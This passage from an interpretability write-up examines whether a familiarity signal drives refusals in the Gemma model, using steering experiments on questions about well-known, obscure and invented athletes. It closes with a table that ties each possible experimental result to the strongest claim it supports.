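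Refusal in this model therefore responds to a signal that can be wrong, since the model stopped refusing questions about invented athletes even though it had no facts about them to retrieve. The experiment doesn't establish that this signal normally controls refusal in Gemma, because Brzezinka changed the activations throughout the answer, not just while the model was processing the question. His direction may also include other differences between the groups, such as the form of the names.

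Familiarity doesn't explain all of Gemma's refusals either. Among the well-known athletes, a measure of familiarity predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.955, although the model refused only seven. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the AUROC was about 0.6. Brzezinka found a separate direction in a later layer that reduced refusals about unfamiliar athletes but had no effect on those about well-known ones. The model's caution about biographies, which it doesn't show with cities, also influences its refusals.

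The experiment asked only one question about each athlete, who the person was, so it can't show whether refusal depends on the particular fact requested. A researcher could test this by asking Gemma for several facts about the same athlete and then forcing an answer to each question. If Gemma refuses more often on the facts it gets wrong when forced to answer, its refusals contain information that familiarity with the athlete can't provide. If it answers all the questions about some athletes and refuses all those about others, familiarity is enough to explain the refusals.

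### Results and the strongest claims they permit

| Result at fixed popularity | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Confidence no longer separates right from wrong answers, and the interval is narrow | This signal adds little or nothing to popularity on these questions |
| Confidence separates them across entities, but not among questions about one entity | The signal follows the entity more closely than page views do, and finer familiarity could explain it |
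| Confidence separates them within one entity, but not when subject and answer appear together equally often | The signal goes beyond familiarity with the entity, but it may reflect either a learned fact or an association between names |
| Confidence about similar invented people predicts the right answers equally well | The model can tell which questions are easy to guess |
| Confidence separates them only when agreement among the model's answers varies | The model has information about how stable its answers are, which won't expose errors it repeats |
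| Confidence still separates them after all these controls together | The signal contains information about correctness that the measured alternatives do not explain, and access to retrieval is a reasonable hypothesis |
| Confidence rises after the model learns the fact, but not after equal exposure to the subject or to a false pairing | Confidence depends on the particular fact |
| Among wrong answers, confidence predicts which facts the model recovers with help, after the same controls | The model has some information about facts it has stored but can't currently recall |
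| Changing a familiarity signal changes how often the model refuses | Familiarity can drive refusal in this model |
| The model refuses more often on the facts it would get wrong about the same entity | Refusal contains information beyond familiarity with the entity, though guessing and association remain possible causes |
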